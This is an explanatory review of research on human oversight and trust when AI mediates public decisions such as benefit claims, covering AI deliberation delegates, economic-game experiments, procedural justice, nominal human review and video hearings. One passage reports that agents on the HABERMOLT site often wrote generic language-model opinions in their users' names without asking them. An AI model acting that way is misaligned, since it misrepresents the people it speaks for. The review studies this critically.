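A person with an AI delegate need not take part at all. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and stores the answers in a written profile. It then regularly checks for new discussions and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user's views. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the statements proposed by other agents, and can add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from the agents' rankings.

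The user can change or withdraw anything her agent has done, and a weekly email shows her the action most likely to misrepresent her. Her agent's votes count unless she objects, so she is on the loop. The site also fills gaps in these votes by placing each newly proposed statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents update their rankings.

By the time of the study, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site itself and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The few revisions might mean that the agents represented their users well, but other evidence suggests that the agents often wrote what a language model would say about the topic anyway. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each discussion, where 1 means the same. Opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative averaged 0.745,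 compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 independently written opinions began with the same phrase.

Only 33 opinions followed such an interview, and the users involved had chosen to take a closer interest, which may have made their views more distinctive. However, longer profiles did not make agents' opinions more distinctive. A user who notices a mistake can correct her profile, but this changes only what her agent does in future. She has to find and fix its earlier contributions herself, and a more active agent will have made more of them.

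The winning statements also tended to be vague. In a comparison of ten ways to produce a group statement, two AI judges found that the site's own method best represented the agents' opinions. But they rated its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Asking a single AI to write something specific raised these ratings to 3.9 and 2.9, but one of the judges found the result much less representative.

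A claimant would most obviously use a delegate to argue her case with the agency. A delegate that filled gaps in its knowledge with typical opinions would be dangerous, because her case may depend on something unusual, such as the loan from her sister. The delegate would need to ask her about the deposit first.

### How people treat someone represented by an AI

Officers might also treat a claimant differently if they knew that an AI was acting for her. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested this with 2,905 people playing five games for money. One player in each pair could have ChatGPT make decisions for her. She still received the winnings, so a partner who treated the AI badly was taking money from her.

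Besides the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, the games included a stag hunt, in which players earn the most if both cooperate, but a player who doubts her partner can choose a safe option. In the coordination game, both players earned more if they independently picked the same item from a list.

| Choice | When a human decided for the partner | When ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
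| Trusted the partner in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular item in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |

Players also offered less money to a partner represented by ChatGPT. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, points out that ChatGPT mostly made generous and cooperative choices, so people were guarding against selfishness that was rare. Adapting ChatGPT to its user's personality, based on seven short questions, did not change how partners treated the user.

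When players could not tell whether their partner had handed the decision to ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did with a human, even though they expected many partners to have done so. Partners delegated 41% of decisions when they could hide it and 38% when they could not.

The way the researchers asked may explain part of this pattern. Players who would know about the AI made two choices in each game, one in case a human decided and one in case ChatGPT did, while players who would not know made only one. Seeing the two options side by side may have encouraged the first group to treat them differently. The data are also old, since Dvorak and colleagues posted the results as *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* in January 2024, when people had much less experience with AI. Still, prior experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the effect among the people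 they tested.

A claimant with an honest AI delegate could therefore get a worse hearing if she disclosed the AI, and hiding it would protect her only until somebody found out. She might do better to use the AI to prepare her case and then speak to the officer herself, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

### Which kind of trust, and compared with what

"Trust" covers different things in these studies, and several did not measure it directly.

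| Study | What it measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues | Judgements of the sender's character, close to interpersonal trust | The same message without a label |
| Schilke and Reimann | Interpersonal trust in someone who uses AI | Someone who does not disclose AI use |
| Röttger and colleagues | Interpersonal trust, with money at stake | The writers' own text |
| Parisi and colleagues | Preferences and feeling heard, but not trust directly | Text chat without a facilitator |
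| Tessler and colleagues, on the 2024 experiments | Approval of the statement and a sense of influence | Statements written by human mediators |
| Fulay and colleagues | Process trust, and respect for other participants | The decision without the display |
| Low and colleagues | How opinions differed and how often users revised them | Opinions written after an interview on the topic |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Interpersonal trust, with money at stake | A partner who decides for herself |

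None of these comparisons included an in-person meeting. The closest evidence comes from *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, which compared in-person and online discussion at the Finnish Citizens' Parliament. Participants in the groups with Stanford's automated moderator felt the least heard, even though the moderator took over less of the exchange than an AI that drafts the group's position or speaks for an absent person.

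There is evidence that people often like AI go-betweens and can use them to find common ground. But a benefits agency that replaced interviews with one could not cite an experiment in which a claimant and an officer came to trust each other as much as they would have in person.

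## Surveys and hearing records: the person about whom the decision is made

A benefits officer who reviews a claim on screen may catch an error, but the claimant doesn't see the review. The claimant gets a letter with the decision, perhaps with a line saying that a member of staff has checked it. How much that line matters to the claimant depends on what people want from whoever decides about them, and on whether they can tell a real review from a nominal one.

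### Why people accept decisions they dislike

Research on procedural justice examines how people judge the way a decision was made, apart from whether it went in their favor. Its main finding is that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they had a chance to speak and the decision-maker treated them with respect and was visibly neutral. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), which applies this research to AI, adds that a procedure seems fairer when people have a legitimate way to contest the decision. People also consider an appeal fairer if someone new hears it than if the original decision-maker does.

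Being heard can matter to people even when it doesn't change the decision. In an experiment reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set students a work target. Students who could give their opinion beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who could speak only after the experimenter had announced the final target still thought it fairer than those who could not speak at all. This is a reason to give people a hearing, but also to be suspicious of an agency that offers hearings and then ignores what people say.

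An approval on a screen provides very little of this. The claimant can enter facts on a form, but she can't answer a doubt the officer has while reading it. The officer may be neutral, but the claimant can't see that. The letter can be polite, although politeness from a template is weak evidence of respect. A right of appeal can survive the move to a screen if the agency tells her about it and a different officer hears the case.

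People don't always see a human decider as fairer. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, describes a study of university admissions in which people thought algorithmic decisions were fairer than human ones. People preferred a human for tasks that seemed to need intuition and subjective judgement. A benefit claim could seem suited to a computer when the task is adding up wages, but to a person when the task is deciding whether a deposit from the claimant's sister was a loan.

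### Telling people that a human is still involved

Naomi Aoki tested the effect of telling people that a human is still in the decision loop. The online experiment, published in 2021, concerned care plans that an AI would help prepare for people receiving nursing care in Japan. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, a review of research on trust in public-sector AI, more people trusted an AI-assisted plan over one made without AI if they had been told this. Explaining why the government wanted to use AI made little difference.

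Aoki measured trust before anyone had dealt with the system, and the review warns against applying the result to other places and services. But other experiments have mostly had similar results. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people thought AI was a more legitimate decision-maker when it supported officials than when it replaced them. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in Britain about applications for visas and parking permits. Human involvement tended to make the use of AI more acceptable, but had less effect on whether people thought it fair.

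In the largest recent test, conducted in December 2024, researchers asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary medical visits involving AI. According to Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?*, the visits differed in six ways, including whether a clinician was present and how good the AI was. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports how much each feature raised the chance that someone would choose a visit.

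| Feature of the visit | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | 32.5 |
| AI performs as well as a specialist | 24.8 |
| AI performs as well as a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| A clinician is present | 18.4 |
| The US drug regulator has approved the AI | 11.1 |

People therefore valued a clinician about as much as an AI that was as accurate as a general practitioner, and less than a very accurate AI. But the researchers told them how accurate the AI was. A claimant rarely has such a figure, so the presence of a human may be one of the few signs of quality available to her.

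Some studies have detected no effect from human involvement. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an experiment in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight made no detectable difference. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026), Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues had 43 people renew an identity card and apply for social housing at what appeared to be an intelligent kiosk. Some dealt with AI alone, some with AI under human supervision, and some with a human advised by AI. Ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, but with only about 14 people in each, the study could have detected only a large effect.

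Interviews with the same 43 people were more informative. The interviewees wanted oversight to be meaningful, not symbolic. They also wanted a conversation before the decision, so that the decision would take account of their circumstances, and another afterwards to help them appeal. A supervisor who only approves the kiosk's output would not have either conversation with them.

Even where the assurance works, it doesn't fully make up for using AI. The 2021 systematic review describes a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than decisions by people alone. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* found the same order for trust in summaries of clinical trials, which was highest for humans working alone and lowest for AI without human involvement.

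### What benefit claimants prefer

Most of these surveys asked the general public, few of whom depend on the decisions they were asked about. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared people who receive benefits with people who don't, in three studies with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain.

In the first two studies, participants chose between a public servant and a faster AI that wrongly refused more claims. For example, the AI might decide in seven weeks instead of the usual eight but make 5% more wrongful refusals. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). For each week saved, they would accept an increase in wrongful refusals of 2.4 percentage points in the United States and 5 in Britain.

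Claimants were less willing to let the AI decide, by about 6 points on the scale in both countries. A third study suggested that they cared roughly as much as other people did about wrongful refusals, but considerably less about speed. This is a little surprising, since claimants are the ones who have to wait for the money.

In the British study, Dong and colleagues told some participants that a claimant who felt the AI had wrongly refused her could ask for human redress. These participants believed she would have a chance to appeal, but their preferences hardly changed, and the results rule out all but a small effect. According to the Max Planck Institute's press release on the study, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the information slightly increased trust. Both findings may be right if people trusted the AI slightly more but still didn't want it to decide.

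This result concerns an appeal after the decision, so it doesn't contradict Aoki's result about a human who takes part beforehand. Someone who needs the money for this month's rent has good reason to care more about avoiding a wrongful refusal than about overturning one later. The appeal result is harder to reconcile with the experiment in which a right to contest raised perceived fairness, though people can think a procedure fair and still prefer another.

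Dong and colleagues also asked claimants and people who did not receive benefits to guess each other's answers. People who did not receive benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide, by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 in the British one, where they earned money for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant, or having once claimed another benefit, made no detectable difference. British claimants guessed the other group's answers fairly accurately. The study didn't test officials, who deal with more claimants than most people do. But if officials make the same mistake, they can't reliably learn what a claimant wants by imagining her answer instead of asking her.

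The more a British participant objected to a particular AI system, the more they expected to lose trust in a government that adopted it (the correlation was 0.77 among claimants). In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an experiment with scenarios about tax, welfare and bail, describing the practical benefits of AI in routine tasks raised people's trust in government but weakened their sense of control. An agency that measured only trust would have missed the second effect.

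### Trust in a review that nobody has seen

Participants in Aoki's experiment read that a human was in the loop, but they didn't watch anyone review a care plan. The statement would have been just as true if the human had approved the plans without checking them. Cigna could have accurately told its customers that a doctor had signed every denial, although its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Telling people that a human is involved can therefore raise trust whether or not the review stops any errors.

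Koulu makes a similar point about European policy in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*. Human oversight appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to require and observe, but Koulu warns that it may become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

Two German experiments show how trust and accuracy can diverge. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues asked people to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when an AI only highlighted features of the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. People in the second group were also more likely to think the doctor overlooked what was unique about them, but they were not significantly less willing to follow the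 advice.

The second experiment, with 570 people, repeated this comparison and varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. The loss of trust disappeared if the doctor had first examined the images independently. But among the physicians who classified heart sounds with a failing AI, those who formed their own view first were no more accurate overall than the others. A clinic that adopted this order and told patients about it might gain their trust without making better diagnoses.

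People had no way to check, so this doesn't show that they are easily fooled. Many of them also want something more specific from the human than a signature. One mother in *Between Hope and Skepticism*, an interview study of parents of chronically ill children, would accept reminders and alerts from an AI, but for serious choices she wanted "a real doctor who can see and understand my child's unique needs". A reviewer who never meets the child can do only part of that.

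An agency could give a more honest assurance by publishing how many planted errors its officers catch. The American patients gave great weight to information about performance when making their choices, which suggests that people would use such figures. The law professor Nicholson Price, who worked on that study, warns that clinicians may lack the time, training or skill to check an AI at each visit. If so, patients learn little about their safety from a promise that a clinician will be present.

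### People who felt filtered out

For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2024), Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues interviewed seven people about decisions others had made about them with the help of AI. Five had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to a service. The researchers also interviewed seven people who develop AI systems or run the companies that make them.

Both groups said that trust in an AI system depended heavily on trust in the people around it. One job applicant said that users of a system should at least tell applicants about it, so that they don't lose their chance because they don't know how it works. An applicant and a recruiter can trust or distrust each other in this way even if they never speak.

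The groups disagreed about what interaction with the system was for. The developers saw it as a way for users to explore a recommendation and ask for explanations. The people being decided about wanted to take part in the decision. The loan applicant wanted to be able to say, "Hey, but look at this and that". Others described themselves as "statistics" or "filtered out". They were less interested in explanations, partly because they had so little power to act on them.

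One interviewee distrusted having a human in the loop and preferred a decision made entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, because with a mixture nobody knows whose judgement takes priority. A claimant who receives a refusal "reviewed by a member of staff" has the same problem, since she can't tell whether to dispute the officer's reasoning or the system's data.

A developer in the study was willing to assume that trust was intact as long as people used the system and did not complain much. That assumption is unsafe when people don't know they can complain or have given up. Amsterdam piloted a system called Smart Check, which scored benefit applications for signs of fraud and sent high-scoring ones to staff for closer examination. According to the Max Planck Institute, it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective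 way to contest the suspicion. The city suspended it in 2025, after criticism from advocacy groups, lawyers and researchers.

Seven interviews can't show how common these views are. Vereschak and colleagues recruited participants partly through friends and colleagues, and four of the seven had a background in computing or engineering. None described a claim for benefits. People with less education or more at stake might object more strongly, or might be less used to questioning a decision.

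### Hearings by video

Courts have run the closest real-world test of what happens when a human still makes the decision but no longer meets the person in person. In June 1999, Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, moved most of its bail hearings for serious crimes to closed-circuit television. The judge sat in the courtroom and saw the defendant on a screen from another location. Hearings for homicide and sexual assault were still held in person.

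*Efficiency and Cost* (Diamond, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) compared bail amounts over roughly eight years before and eight years after a county moved hearings for some offences to video. Average bail rose by 51% for those offences, and the study found no comparable rise for offences that still had live hearings. The county had returned to live hearings by the time the study appeared, after defendants sued.

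The county did not choose cases at random, so something other than the switch might have raised bail for the affected offences. Homicide cases are an imperfect comparison because a harsher attitude to drug crime, for example, could raise bail in drug cases but not in homicide cases. But bail rose at the time of the switch, so a gradual change in attitudes is a less convincing explanation.

It is less clear why video hearings led to higher bail. The picture was poor, and defendants could not easily speak privately with their lawyers in the courtroom. A modern video call with a private line to the lawyer might do much less harm. The study also did not establish which defendants deserved the higher amounts, so it shows that bail rose but not that the judges' decisions became less accurate.

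*Remote Adjudication in Immigration* (Eagly, 2015) found that detained immigrants in American deportation cases were more likely to be ordered deported if they appeared by video than if they appeared in person. Yet judges did not reject the claims of those on video at a higher rate. The difference arose earlier, because people on video were less likely to find a lawyer, apply to stay in the country or ask to leave voluntarily, which avoids some of the penalties of deportation.

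Video hearings often serve remote detention centres, where lawyers are scarce, so distance may explain part of this. Eagly controlled for many differences between cases but could not assign people to video at random. Some people heard by video may have believed that the hearing was not their real day in court. Others may have been unable to follow it or to show the judge a document.

The result matters for human-in-the-loop design because a study of the judges' rulings alone would have missed the harm. An officer's catch rate covers only the wrong decisions that reach her, so it doesn't include a claimant who is too discouraged by the process to apply, or who leaves out the loan because nobody has asked about the deposit.

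Video also brings in people who would otherwise have no hearing. A claimant with small children, a disability or an employer who won't give her the morning off may find a call much easier than a trip to an office. *How Courts Embraced Technology, Met the Pandemic Challenge, and Revolutionized Their Operations* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2021) reports that participation rose in some American civil courts after they moved hearings online. The pandemic changed which cases came to court and how busy people were, so this is weak evidence about ordinary years. Even if video does bring more people to hearings, it could make each of them less effective once there.

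An agency that offered interviews by video would therefore need to record how many claimants attended, what they raised, how many brought someone to help them, and how many appealed. Letting claimants choose between video and an office visit would preserve the gains in access, but it would make the two groups harder to compare, because those who chose to travel might have the most complicated cases.

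### Whose choices oversight protects

Eugene Yu Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight more generally for this neglect of the affected person. Ji accepts the evidence that AI can distort the judgement of the people who use it, but objects that researchers mostly study whether a judge, doctor or caseworker decides well with an AI's help. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person subject to the decision "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" it.

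Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she faces a life-changing and largely irreversible choice as her own, aware of the alternatives she is giving up. Ji argues that an AI system can leave a person with many apparent options while weakening her ability to work out what she wants, to question the choices on offer and to change course. The danger is greatest for people who have few advisers and could not easily recover from a mistake. A recommendation that a richer person would weigh against other advice may become their only guide.

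The criticism is fair as a description of most experiments on reviewers. They measure the officer's accuracy, her confidence and how often she follows the machine, while the claimant appears only as a file. But research on the officer still helps the claimant. If the system has counted a claimant's wages twice, she needs someone to notice, however much room she has to reflect on her future.

The best reply to Ji comes from research on recourse, which focuses on the person affected by a decision. Researchers propose telling her what would have to change for her to get a different result, rather than how the system works. A refused claimant might learn that she would qualify if her monthly income were 200 euros lower. Later researchers require that the change be within her power and that the steps towards it be feasible. Some philosophers also argue that people should have a lasting ability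 to reverse unfavourable decisions, not just a way to reverse a single one.

Ji calls this a major advance, but objects that recourse usually starts from a fixed goal, such as getting a loan or a university place, and doesn't help a person decide whether that goal is worth pursuing. The objection is strong for career advice but weaker for benefits decisions, where the claimant already has a goal, such as paying her rent.

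Recourse has a more practical weakness for her. Advice about what to change is normally based on the assumption that the agency's record is correct. The claimant whose sister lent her money needs the agency to accept that the deposit was a loan, not income, so she must be able to dispute the facts and reach someone with the authority to correct them. Legal rights to human intervention exist partly for this purpose.

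Ji also proposes "counterfactual reparation", which means restoring options that a person lost because of a system's mistake. Organisations would record the assumptions behind each recommendation, let people revisit decisions, and help them return to paths they had abandoned. Suppose the claimant gave up a training course when the agency wrongly refused her claim. Paying the arrears would not give her back her place. It is difficult to say how far the agency's duty should extend here, because she might have left the course anyway, and the officer who corrects the error will usually have no record that she was enrolled.
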